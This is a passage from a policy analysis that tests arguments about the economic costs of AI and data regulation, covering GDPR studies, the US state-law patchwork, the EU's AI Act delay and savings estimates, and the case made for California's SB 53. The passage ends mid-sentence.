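1. Early regulation costs small firms proportionally more than large ones. Supported, for rules that cover small firms. Frontier safety rules with a $500 million revenue threshold exempt them from the heavier duties.
2. Established companies gain as a result. Partly supported. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, an American law review article, reports worrying signs for startups and market concentration. Under frontier safety rules, however, the established companies bear most of the cost themselves.
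3. Regulation slows innovation. Partly supported. Venture deals fell relative to the United States and German firms' innovations became less radical, but several studies found no overall decline.
4. Regulation explains why Europe trails the United States in digital technology. Not supported. The studies estimate changes after 2018, and the gap is older than that.
5. National strength depends on leading in AI. Not tested. This is a claim about military and economic power, on which privacy research has no bearing.
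6. Different state laws add costs that Congress could remove by overriding them. Not tested, because the studies did not measure the cost of differences between laws.

Brookings' *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* warns against generalising from the GDPR to all technology regulation, partly because researchers must measure innovation through proxies such as patents or research spending, each of which captures only one aspect of it. This caution applies most to the third premise. The first premise depends less on such proxies, because compliance spending is a cost to firms whether or not it changes what they invent.

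Opponents of regulation can do without the fourth premise. If an AI law would burden startups and slow useful products, that counts against it regardless of what caused Europe's older lag. But they need the sixth premise to show that Congress should override the states, because a state could also address the first three by writing a lighter law or exempting small firms.

### Does the GDPR support the patchwork argument?

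The GDPR largely replaced national data protection laws with one regulation. AEI, which says the GDPR stifled business, also notes that the law was partly meant to harmonise rules across the EU. The losses economists measured after May 2018 therefore followed a move from many laws towards one. They may show that a single continent-wide rule can be expensive, but they are not evidence that many rules cost more than one.

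If a company pays F to comply with one law and an extra d for each further law that differs from the first, complying with n laws costs F + (n − 1)d. If F is $1 million and d is $50,000, one law costs $1 million, three different laws cost $1.1 million, and 50 cost $3.45 million. GDPR studies provide some evidence on F, but the patchwork argument is about n and d.

Trump's order refers to 50 state regimes, but a state without an AI law adds no compliance costs, and most of the 900 bills Thierer counted were only proposals at the time. Three states currently have frontier safety laws: California, New York and Illinois. New York took nearly all its definitions from California, so the differences between those two laws should be small. Illinois also requires third-party evaluation, so complying with its law probably adds more to a company's costs. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would remove the duplication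 but extend outside audits to every large frontier developer in the country. A single national law can cost a company more than several lighter state laws if legislators base it on the strictest of them.

Defenders of the patchwork argument can reply that the GDPR never fully unified Europe. National authorities enforce it, some more strictly than others. *Europe's TechReg Paradox*, published by the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, counts nearly 100 new technology laws and more than 270 regulatory bodies across the EU over the past decade, and blames them for inconsistent rules and enforcement. Four of the studies Johnson reviews found larger effects where businesses considered the regulator strict. In Finland, researchers found that a later national law, not the GDPR, had harmed medical registry research.

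The reply shows that some differences between European countries remained, but not how much they hurt firms. The four studies indicate that strict enforcement hurts more than lax enforcement, which would be true even if every country had an equally strict regulator. To measure the effect of the differences themselves, researchers would need to compare firms that deal with several regulators with similar firms that deal with one, under equally strict rules.

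If divergent enforcement does serious harm, that is also a problem for the Obernolte-Trahan draft. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government, which Trahan's office describes as "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers". This structure resembles the GDPR's. Supporters value it because states could keep enforcing the law if federal officials neglected it, but companies could still face different interpretations in different states.

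The GDPR's harmonisation and uneven enforcement give no reason to prefer a single federal standard to a moratorium with no standard, because both would end the patchwork. In the calculation above, compliance costs F under a federal standard and nothing under a moratorium, so the choice depends on whether the standard would prevent enough harm to justify F. The patchwork argument concerns only the cost of having several laws, so it does not help to decide this.

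Not having a standard can also cause problems. American Action Forum describes how the White House, worried about cyberattacks, used export control law to order Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users to avoid breaking the order. With a statute, the company could have known in advance what the government would require, though the dispute might still have happened.

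## The European case for delaying and simplifying AI rules

European advocates of simplification generally accept that AI needs binding rules but object to how the EU introduced them. They argue that legislators passed many overlapping digital laws, then set AI Act deadlines that fell before the technical standards were ready. This argument has had more practical success than the American one. The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by at least a year, while Congress has not overridden any state AI law.

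### Duties due before the standards

The AI Act follows the model of EU product safety law. It states general requirements, such as effective human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards" from European standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if they do, regulators presume that they comply with the law. In some cases they can then assess their own products instead of paying an outside body to do it.

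According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied its simplification proposals, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of 31 August 2025. Many member states also missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Without such an authority, a country cannot approve the bodies that carry out outside assessments. The duties for the listed sensitive areas were still due to start on 2 August 2026.

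A ten-person company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, would have had three options in early 2026. It could have paid lawyers to guess what effective human oversight would mean, then rebuilt the product if the standard turned out differently. It could have waited for the standard and risked selling an unlawful product in August, or it could have left the market. Money spent on a wrong guess doesn't protect applicants, so even supporters of strict rules have a reason to delay them until the standards are ready.

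In a Commission consultation, 77.5% of companies developing AI named this timing problem as their main difficulty with the Act. The Commission also surveyed 44 companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and 75% of those answering complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance. Larger companies tended to ask for changes to the law, while small ones put more weight on guidelines, toolkits and subsidised assessments, which the Commission could provide without delaying the rules.

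Standards for the AI Act would not remove the separate problem of overlapping laws. A company that wants to check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently may need data on ethnicity, which the GDPR generally forbids it to process. The AI Act makes an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, so developers of less risky systems have a harder time testing for bias. The Commission proposed extending the exception to all AI systems and models.

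Consumer groups and some standards bodies opposed a delay, warning that companies would stop investing in compliance if they expected deadlines to move. A delay also penalises firms that prepared on time, since they have already paid for work that their competitors can put off.

### What the chief executives and Draghi asked for

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, published an open letter to the Commission. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules and asked it to "stop the clock" for two years on the AI Act's duties for both general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The Commission publicly refused the next day. The letter is good evidence of what large European companies wanted, but not of what the rules would cost them. Mistral also had a direct interest, because the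 duties on general-purpose models apply to it.

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former president of the European Central Bank, gave the simplification campaign much of its authority. In 2024 he delivered a report on European competitiveness that the Commission's president had requested. According to the European Parliament Think Tank (2025), he recommended simpler rules and more investment in connectivity, computing and electronics. EPICENTER takes its count of European technology laws and regulators from his report.

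In his speech *Mario Draghi in Brussels* on 16 September 2025, Draghi (2025) asked for less than the chief executives had. He said that the AI Act's first rules had taken effect "without major complications", and that guidelines and codes of practice had clarified what developers of general-purpose models must do. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He also wanted regulators to judge models after release, by their actual capabilities and demonstrated risks.

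The condition he set for ending the pause is hard to meet. While the rules are suspended, researchers can learn whether standards are ready, but they learn most about a rule's drawbacks once companies have to follow it. Trials in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, could provide some evidence earlier. Without them, a pause on these terms could continue indefinitely.

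Draghi blamed Europe's weakness in AI on more than regulation. He said the United States had produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, China 15 and the EU three. His explanations included problems that simplifying the AI Act would not fix: scarce funding for young companies, national barriers that stop them from growing across the EU, and industrial electricity that costs more than twice as much as in America.

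Draghi's strongest words on regulation were about the GDPR. He called for a "radical simplification" of the law and of member states' "gold-plating", meaning national requirements that go beyond EU law. Contributors to Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, make similar complaints, and add that the GDPR's limits on collecting and keeping data make it harder to build large AI training datasets. Draghi supported his call with one figure, saying the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones.

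### How economists arrived at 20%

Draghi did not name his source, but the figure and the comparison match those in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, a 2024 working paper by Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues. This is the cloud-computing study whose estimate Martin and von Grafenstein do not accept. The economists inferred the 20% price increase from changes in what companies bought and did not observe it directly.

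Researchers obtained records from a large cloud provider showing how much data each customer stored and how much computation it used from 2015 to 2021. They compared companies that had used only European data centres before the GDPR with companies that had used only American ones, leaving out multinationals because the law covers only part of their data. In the second year after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than they would have if they had followed the American trend. They did not necessarily delete anything, since their storage may have grown more slowly than that of the American companies.

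A fall in storage does not by itself reveal a cost. To estimate one, Demirer and colleagues assumed that firms choose the cheapest mix of computation (C) and data (D) for their needs. In their model, the mix depends on the price of data (p_D) and the price of computation (p_C):

C / D = k × (p_D / p_C)^σ

Here k reflects how productively a firm uses computation, and σ measures how readily firms replace data with computation when data becomes more expensive. The economists estimated σ from how firms reacted to changes in cloud prices. Their estimates ranged from 0.32 to 0.44 across industries, so firms found it hard to replace one with the other.

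After the GDPR, a European firm storing data also had to secure it, answer customers' requests about it and risk a fine. The economists treated these burdens as a hidden surcharge, λ, which raises the true price of data from p_D to (1 + λ) × p_D. If European firms shift from data towards computation by more than cloud prices explain, the economists attribute the rest of the shift to λ.

If σ is 0.4 and firms use 8% more computation per gigabyte than expected from cloud prices, then (1 + λ)^0.4 = 1.08, and the surcharge λ is about 21%. If σ is 0.8, the same 8% shift gives a surcharge of only about 10%. The estimate therefore depends heavily on σ, as well as on the records of what firms bought.

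The estimate also depends on the assumption that computing technology in each European industry would have followed the American trend without the GDPR. If European firms changed how they used computation for some other reason, the estimate would include the effect of that change as a cost of the law. The economists ruled out several simpler explanations. They found similar results for companies that used no other cloud provider and for startups, which rarely have their own servers. They also found no difference between European and American trends in cloud prices.

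Martin and von Grafenstein object to the finding of a large fall in data storage among manufacturers. Demirer and colleagues point out that these firms also hold data on employees and customers, and may find it easier to do without some of it. In their model, the cost of data rises least for manufacturers, by 15%, compared with 28% for software companies. This answers part of the objection, but their explanation for the large fall in storage remains a conjecture.

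The study also provides little support for Draghi's point about gold-plating. The economists found that storage fell more in countries where businesses considered the regulator strict, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also did not measure extra national legislation, which is different from strict enforcement.

### From the cost of data to the cost of production

Data is a small share of most companies' costs, so a 20% rise in the cost of data increases their total costs by much less. The current version of the paper, revised in February 2026, puts the average rise at 22% and examines its effect on production costs.

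| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Rise in the cost of storing and processing data together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Share of storage and processing in total costs | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Rise in total production costs | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The second row is much smaller than the first because computation accounts for 77% of the combined cost of storing and processing data. The last row is roughly the second multiplied by the third. For a software company with costs of €10 million, the estimated burden is about €62,000 a year. The economists' range for software is 0.29% to 1.57% because estimates of companies' spending on information technology vary.

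Though small in percentage terms, these costs total €18.1 billion a year across the three industries, according to Demirer and colleagues. This estimate excludes the benefits of privacy, any products that companies never developed, and fixed costs such as employing a data protection officer. The figures of 0.1% to 0.6% therefore cover only one kind of cost, rather than the GDPR's whole effect on the economy.

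The 22% figure appeared after Draghi's speech, but the smaller figure for production costs was already available. The abstract of the version that Demirer and colleagues dated 4 December 2024, nine months before he spoke, gives a 20% rise in the cost of data and, in the next sentence, a 0.1% to 0.5% rise in production costs. The abstract of the first version, from early 2024, gave the 20% figure but none for production costs, so someone relying on it could have missed the second number. Draghi quoted the 20% accurately, but his audience could easily have thought the burden was much larger than the economists estimated.

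### Would AI companies be hit harder?

Draghi was talking about AI companies, which use far more data than a typical manufacturer. The study does not examine AI companies separately, but its method suggests how the cost might differ for them.

If an AI company spent 70% of its budget on storing and processing data, and that cost rose by 5.3%, as it did for software companies, its total costs would rise by 3.7%, six times the software estimate. But many AI companies spend heavily on computation and relatively little on storage. If data made up 5% of their combined storage and processing costs, a 28% rise in the cost of data would add 1.4% to those costs and about 1% to the total. AI companies could therefore face a larger burden than other software firms, but one far below 20% of their costs.

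The cost of data may also rise less for them. The rise was 29% for the fifth of firms that relied least on computation and 19% for the fifth that relied on it most. The difference by firm size was even larger, with 29% for the smallest firms and 14% for the largest. So a small European AI startup is more likely than a large developer to fit Draghi's description.

More importantly, Draghi used the 20% figure to support a claim the study didn't test. Just before citing it, he said that legal uncertainty over using public web data to train AI models causes costly delays. Demirer and colleagues estimated what it cost ordinary companies to keep data in the cloud, and their main results stop in March 2020, before the boom in generative AI. A developer that doesn't know whether it may lawfully use a dataset is harmed mainly by the delay, or by having to train a weaker model without the data, and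 cloud records don't measure either effect. Draghi may be right that legal uncertainty causes these delays, but the 20% figure is not evidence that it does.

### How the Commission calculated its savings

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws. The Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR and other rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity, and the AI Omnibus would amend the AI Act. The European Commission reached its estimate of up to €429.5 million a year for the AI changes as follows:

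| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| Delay high-risk duties until standards or similar tools exist | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Replace the duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Reduce paperwork for companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
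| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk class | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The duty on staff training applied to every company using AI, whatever the risk. The Commission's estimate of the saving assumes that the duty cost each company €1,000. In the survey of 44 companies, 36% of those who answered put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, and others put it higher. The Commission chose a much lower figure because large companies were overrepresented in the survey and many companies would train their staff anyway. Both are sensible reasons for a lower figure, but neither shows that it should be €1,000. At €500 per company, the estimated saving would be half as large.

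The 34% comes from the same survey. The Commission asked how much more compliance would cost without standards, and 20% of respondents said at least 80% more, 13% said 50–80% more, 27% said 20–50% more and 40% gave no figure. The average is 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the next two groups at their midpoints and those who gave no figure as zero. Leaving out those who gave no figure raises the average to 57%, and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million a year. The Commission's estimate therefore looks cautious on this point, though the survey is too small to support a precise number.

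The €200–600 million is the Commission's 2021 forecast of the yearly cost of complying with the high-risk duties. The Commission writes that "there are no reliable calculations for compliance costs" under the Act, because most of it does not yet apply. It is also unclear how long the saving would last, because the extra 34% disappears once standards exist, with or without a delay. But a company can avoid the whole cost of complying while the duties are suspended, and the Commission counted only the extra 34%.

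### What the €5 billion covers

The Commission's best-known figure is a saving of at least €5 billion by 2029. This covers both laws, and consists of three years of recurring savings plus one-off savings:

3 × €1.336 billion + €1.044 billion = €5.05 billion

The AI changes contribute at most about €1.3 billion of this, or a quarter. Nearly half comes from simpler rules on cookie banners, which the Commission expects to save €820 million a year. Almost all of the one-off savings come from lighter rules for cloud and other data processing contracts. Both changes are part of the Digital Omnibus. The total is based on all the changes applying from early 2027. It includes savings in all three years from delaying the high-risk duties, although those duties start again in December 2027 for the listed areas.

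These sums are small beside the gap that Draghi described. Even if the EU's information and communication technology sector received the full €429.5 million, the saving would equal only 0.05% of the €791 billion in value added that the sector produced in 2022. For simplification to make Europe noticeably more competitive, most of the gain would have to come from products that companies would otherwise delay or abandon, and the Commission did not estimate how many of those there are.

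### The missing impact assessment

The Commission normally publishes an impact assessment with a major proposal that compares the costs and benefits of several options. For the two Omnibus laws, it published only the staff working document. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) objects that this document counts savings but hardly any costs. For example, companies must adapt to the new rules, and governments must pay for the training they now have to encourage.

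The registration change is the clearest example. The Commission expected it to save €100 per company. Under the Act, a company can decide that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow task, and registering the system lets the authorities see that decision. Without a register, regulators may have to spend more to find companies that decided wrongly. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that these costs could exceed the saving, which is less than €150,000 a year across the EU. Nobody has estimated these costs, but they would not need to be large to exceed that amount.

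The think tank also doubts that European companies would gain most. Large American companies have more lawyers to exploit vague new wording, and they lobbied heavily for the changes. This argument is plausible for the GDPR amendments, because European data protection authorities expect some of them to create new uncertainty. It is less convincing for the delay to the high-risk rules, which also helps small European companies that could not afford to comply without standards.

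In its defence, the Commission said the amendments were targeted and technical, and "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It expected the costs of adapting to be limited. It also wanted to act quickly, which is reasonable when a deadline is less than a year away and a full assessment can take months.

The claim about options is hard to accept for the delay, because there were obvious alternatives. The Commission proposed to start the high-risk duties once standards or other tools were available, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, but they could again arrive before the standards do. An impact assessment could have compared these two approaches and a shorter delay.

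The European Commission acknowledged that a delay would postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, such as protection from discrimination, so the Delors Centre goes too far when it suggests that the Commission considered no harmful effects. The Commission judged the delay proportionate because applying the duties on time might be "practically not feasible or extremely costly". It expected no change in safety, on the grounds that the requirements themselves would stay the same. But delaying a safety requirement also delays the protection it gives against accidents, so the Commission should have applied its reasoning about rights to safety too.

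### What the AI Omnibus changed and left in place

The delay became law in July 2026 and moved the deadlines for the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Act's ban on certain uses of AI remains in force, and the delay does not remove the core requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight.

The AI Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models either, although the chief executives had also asked for a pause on these. The Commission gained its power to fine developers in August 2026, as planned. The EU delayed its rules for hiring software and medical devices but kept its frontier safety rules on schedule, so the AI Omnibus does not show that Europe has retreated from regulating frontier AI.

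Simplification can also mean stronger central enforcement. The Commission proposed that its own AI Office should supervise many systems built on general-purpose models, instead of leaving them to 27 sets of national authorities. It estimated that this would take 55 EU staff, compared with at least 117 across the member states. Many businesses and governments wanted this because companies would have one regulator and small countries would not have to compete with industry for scarce experts.

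### Readiness and competitiveness

The case for delay combines two arguments that need different evidence. The readiness argument is that companies should not have to meet a duty before they can find out how. Testing it means checking whether the standards exist, whether each country has named its authorities and whether there are enough approved bodies to assess products. In 2025 the standards did not exist, and many countries had no authority in place. Studies of the GDPR are irrelevant to this argument, which would be just as strong if the GDPR had cost companies nothing.

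The lack of standards and authorities justifies delaying the requirements only until both are in place, and it does not justify weakening them. The argument for delay applied less well to general-purpose models, whose developers already had a code of practice and guidelines. Draghi's own remarks about the code and guidelines support keeping those developers' duties unchanged.

The competitiveness argument is that the rules would leave European companies behind even if the standards were ready. If this is right, a delay is not enough and the EU should permanently lighten the rules. For now, supporters of this argument have to rely on forecasts or on evidence from the GDPR. The cloud study gives them some support, because it suggests that data rules raise costs most for small firms, which the high-risk duties also cover. But it also suggests a small effect on total costs, and it did not measure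 whether companies produced less or lost customers to American rivals.

The Commission's own forecasts are inconclusive. In 2021 it expected a provider of a high-risk system to pay at most about €10,000 to comply, plus €3,000 to €7,500 in some cases to verify compliance. Costs of that size would rarely stop an established company from launching a product, though they could matter to a very small one. In early 2027 the Commission plans to publish a review of the combined effect of its digital laws, and in 2029 it plans to evaluate the AI Act. By the end of 2029 the high-risk duties will have applied for about two years in the listed areas and for less than a year and a half in regulated products.

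## The safety case: why its advocates say the costs are small

Advocates of AI safety rules argue that earlier digital laws did less economic damage than critics say, and that rules for frontier developers should do even less because they are narrow. They rarely claim that regulation has no costs. They include law professors, privacy researchers and the politicians behind the state laws. Few have collected data of their own, so their argument depends on how well they use other people's data.

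### Other causes of Europe's technology gap

Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, makes the fullest academic version of the argument. A professor at Columbia Law School, she accepts that Europe is far behind. European companies account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American companies for 73%. She attributes most of the gap to four causes other than digital regulation:

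- The EU's digital market is fragmented. A company that expands across it has to deal with 24 official languages and different national taxes and laws.
- European capital markets are less developed, so growing companies struggle to raise money.
- Harsh bankruptcy laws discourage founders from taking risks.
- Europe does too little to attract skilled immigrants.

Bradford's best evidence is timing. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but the EU did not regulate the digital economy heavily until about 2010, when the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. The EU's 2000 law on online services protected platforms from liability much as American law did. A data protection directive had been in force since the 1990s, but she describes it as less protective than the GDPR. Europe therefore had years of light regulation without producing a company like Google.

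This is strong evidence against the claim that regulation explains why Europe first fell behind. It doesn't show that later regulation was harmless, because Europe might have caught up faster after 2010 with lighter rules. Suppose Europe is missing 20 large technology companies, 18 because of Bradford's four causes and two because of regulation. Bradford would be right about the main causes, but Europe would still have had two more large companies without the rules.

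Bradford concedes much of this. The weight of each cause is hard to measure, she writes, and the four she names are probably not the only ones. She accepts that the GDPR burdened small companies most, and thinks it is too early to judge the effect of AI rules. She also points out that the EU has aimed most of its digital enforcement at large American companies and that few critics think this stopped them innovating, though she allows that they might have innovated more without it.

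Bradford is less cautious in the abstract of the published article, where she writes that the gap "should not be attributed to" lax American laws and strict European ones. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) sets her argument against Vance's Paris speech, in which he said regulation had made Europe late to the AI race. She answers that claim well, but she largely agrees with his complaint that the GDPR was hard on small firms.

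Regulation causes some of the fragmentation she describes. She mentions French requirements on software updates and warranties, and a 2019 survey in which more than 60% of European businesses called value-added tax procedures a significant obstacle to trading across the single market. These costs come from differences between national rules, much like the costs in the American patchwork argument, so someone could accept all four of her causes and still want Congress to override state AI laws.

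### Do well-designed rules cost little?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He says this belief assumes that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules greatly slow developers, and that racing ahead makes a country safer.

He argues that a lead would not last, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrinking from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that quickly, a country gains little by giving up safety rules to extend it. But his opponents can use the same figures, because a rule that delays a model by three months uses up half of a six-month lead. Whether such a delay matters depends, as he acknowledges, on what a country could do with a temporary lead.

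The assumption most relevant to competitiveness is that safety rules slow developers. Abiri collects evidence against it from several industries, but some of that evidence is much weaker than he suggests.

He writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies confirms that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation". His source is Cohen and Tubb (2018), *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, which combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. Some of the estimated effects on productivity and competitiveness were positive and others negative, but the most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of countries or regions than of firms or industries.

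Cohen and Tubb tested the Porter hypothesis. The economist Michael Porter argued that strict but flexible rules can push firms to redesign their products, and that the improvements can be worth more than the cost of complying. Bradford also relies on this hypothesis. Cohen and Tubb consider their results consistent with it at the level of countries, while the OECD calls the evidence inconclusive. These mixed results weaken the claim that regulation always harms competitiveness, but they do not show that it usually helps.

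Abiri also counts as "early data from AI-specific regulation" a survey in which 57% of institutional investors named regulatory clarity as the main catalyst for growth in digital assets. Digital assets are cryptocurrencies and similar assets, not AI. According to AMPLYFI (2025), the crypto exchange Coinbase and the consultancy EY-Parthenon surveyed 352 investors for it. Investors who want clarity also do not necessarily want strict rules, since a clear promise not to regulate would provide clarity too.

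His evidence from finance is more relevant. The sandbox run by Britain's financial regulator cut the average time to authorise a product by 40%, and firms that completed their tests there attracted 6.6 times more investment than their peers. However, firms good enough to complete the tests would probably have attracted more investment anyway. Another study he cites found that taking part raised funding by only 15%.

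The 40% saving is measured against the regulator's normal approval process, so it shows that a regulator can make its own requirements less burdensome. A firm that needed no approval would be faster still. The same is true of his figures on American drug regulation, where the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992. These results are good reasons to fund regulators properly and give them deadlines, once legislators have decided to regulate.

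Abiri's evidence from AI is mixed. IBM reported that it cleared data for use about 60% faster after adopting industry standards for recording where data comes from. It adopted them voluntarily, which suggests that some good practices bring companies a net benefit, but not that a law requiring them would. China has required security assessments for generative AI since 2023. Abiri writes that most leading Chinese models passed within weeks once developers had standardised their documents, but that regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months. He mentions the delay to show that Chinese developers are not free of regulation, but it is also evidence that safety rules can slow a release, and he describes six months as a long time in AI.

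He accepts that badly designed rules do harm. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs. Many stopped offering some mortgages or lines of credit. He concludes that how governments regulate matters far more than whether they do.

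The claim that well-designed rules cost little is sensible but hard to test. If people call a rule badly designed whenever it turns out to be expensive, no evidence could show that well-designed rules are expensive. To make the claim testable, advocates would have to say in advance which features keep costs down, such as a revenue threshold, and then check whether rules with those features cost less.

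### A more cautious view from privacy researchers

In September 2026 Plattform Privatheit, a German group of privacy researchers, published a policy paper on data protection and competitiveness. Fraunhofer ISI's *Innovation and Data Protection* (2026), a press release from the institute that coordinates the group, summarises the results. The researchers reviewed existing studies and found that the GDPR's effects depend on the industry, the size of the company and the type of innovation. They concluded that the regulation is neither a barrier to innovation nor an automatic competitive advantage.

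Despite the phrase "neither a barrier", the researchers found that small and young companies often face high bureaucratic hurdles, and for those companies the GDPR is a barrier. Michael Friedewald, who coordinates the group, says the drawbacks mainly affect the small and medium-sized firms that dominate in Europe. He adds that large international corporations can buy companies that develop privacy technology and strengthen their position further.

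Martin and von Grafenstein reviewed the same field and concluded that the GDPR does significant harm. The two reviews disagree less than their main conclusions suggest. The German group rejects the idea of the same effect on every firm, while Martin and von Grafenstein judged the overall balance of different effects. A law can leave most firms unaffected and still reduce innovation overall if it hurts enough young firms.

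Like the European advocates of simplification, the German group blames many of the problems on differing interpretations and slow procedures rather than on the GDPR itself. It recommends more sandboxes and lighter duties for smaller firms where the risk is low. American frontier safety laws already exempt smaller firms from their heavier duties. The AI Act's high-risk rules cover firms of every size, so the group's findings raise more concern about those rules.

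### The arguments for the state laws

California's first attempt at a frontier safety law was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then set up a group of experts whose advice shaped SB 53, according to Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025).

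The experts recommended a "trust, but verify" approach that would reduce risk while supporting innovation. They did not endorse any specific bill, according to a California State Senate press release. Newsom's office describes their report as an analysis of what frontier models can do and the risks they pose, not as an estimate of what a law would cost. Supporters of the state laws made three main arguments that this cost would be low.

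**Developers already do much of what the laws require.** Wiener said that SB 1047 only asked large developers to run safety tests they had repeatedly promised. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said the bill would formalise practices that it and other frontier developers already followed, such as publishing a safety framework. Anthropic knows what this work involves, but it also stood to benefit from a law that made its rivals pay for safety work it was already paying for.

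The extra cost of a law is the cost of what it requires minus what the developer would have spent on the same work anyway. Suppose meeting the requirements costs $10 million a year and a developer already spends $8 million of that. If it would have kept spending that much, the law adds $2 million. If competition would have led it to cut its spending to $3 million, the law adds $7 million, but it also preserves $5 million worth of safety work the developer would have cut.

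Current practice therefore shows that the extra cost is low only if developers would have continued it without the law, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Abiri writes that leading developers promised the White House and the 2023 Bletchley summit that they would help people identify AI-generated content, but that large-scale rollout has been "sporadic to nonexistent". Anthropic itself warned that without a law, developers might cut back their safety programmes to compete. This is a good argument for SB 53, but it implies that the law's cost would grow as competition intensified. It also conflicts with the claim that the same duties cost almost nothing because developers would meet them anyway.

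**The laws cover only the largest developers.** This argument is firmer because anyone can check it against the text of the laws. Fortune (2025) names OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies that must follow SB 53. The argument doesn't establish how much the duties cost companies of this size.

Collin McCune of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said that SB 53 puts startups at a disadvantage. The direct effect should be small, because only startups that train a frontier model have any duties as developers, and the heavier duties apply only once their revenue passes $500 million. An indirect effect is more plausible, because if the law led OpenAI to delay a model, every startup building on that model would have to wait too.

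Narrow coverage may also leave out some dangerous models. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for this reason, arguing that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. He later signed SB 53, which also applies only to models above a compute threshold.

**Investment continues after the laws pass.** On signing SB 53, Newsom said California had proved that it could protect its communities while its AI industry "continues to thrive". Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) supports this by noting that the state is home to 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies and had 15.7% of American AI job postings in 2024, compared with 8.8% in Texas. More than half of the world's venture funding for AI startups that year went to Bay Area companies.

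SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so these figures can't show its impact. They show that the AI industry grew in California under earlier state laws, which placed no comparable duties on frontier developers. In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in effect for less than six weeks, Wiener said it would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

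Supporters can now also point to the AI investment boom, which has continued since the law took effect, but investment can grow quickly even when a law reduces it. For example, if investment rises from $100 billion to $150 billion in the year after a law passes, but would have reached $155 billion without it, the law has reduced investment by $5 billion despite 50% growth. To measure that effect for the actual law, researchers would need a comparison group of similar developers it does not cover, but it covers the leading American ones.

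California's AI boom is evidence against extreme predictions about SB 53, such as a collapse of the state's AI industry, but it doesn't prove that the law is harmless. European venture investment also kept rising after the GDPR took effect in 2018, even though it lagged behind America's. If that lag suggests that the GDPR did harm, then an industry can keep growing under a law that slows it down.

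SB 53 also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to help innovation directly by giving more people access to the computing power AI research needs. Any benefit depends on the state building the cluster.

### Do rules raise trust and adoption?

Some advocates go further and argue that safety rules can offset their own costs by building trust in AI. Bradford reports that the European Commission made this argument when it proposed the AI Act. It said that if people repeatedly see AI endanger safety or violate rights, they will be unwilling to use it, and their mistrust will slow its development. Newsom likewise said that SB 53 "builds public trust". Opponents of regulation accept part of this reasoning, since the White House's AI plan attributes the slow adoption of AI partly to distrust.

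If complying with a rule raises a company's costs by 2% but greater trust raises its sales by 10%, the company will probably gain. This requires the rule to make products safer in a way that customers notice, and customers to buy more as a result. Evidence that people distrust AI doesn't show that this would happen, because they might distrust it just as much after a law passes.

Much of the case relies on analogies. In *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) argue that the AI Act brings consumer trust and legal certainty, and compare it to aviation safety rules. In 1959, a person boarding a flight in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash. The chance is now about 1 in 29 million in the United States and EU. Rules surely contributed, but engines and navigation also improved. The accident rate alone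 does not show how much of the safety gain came from regulation, or how many more people flew because of regulation.

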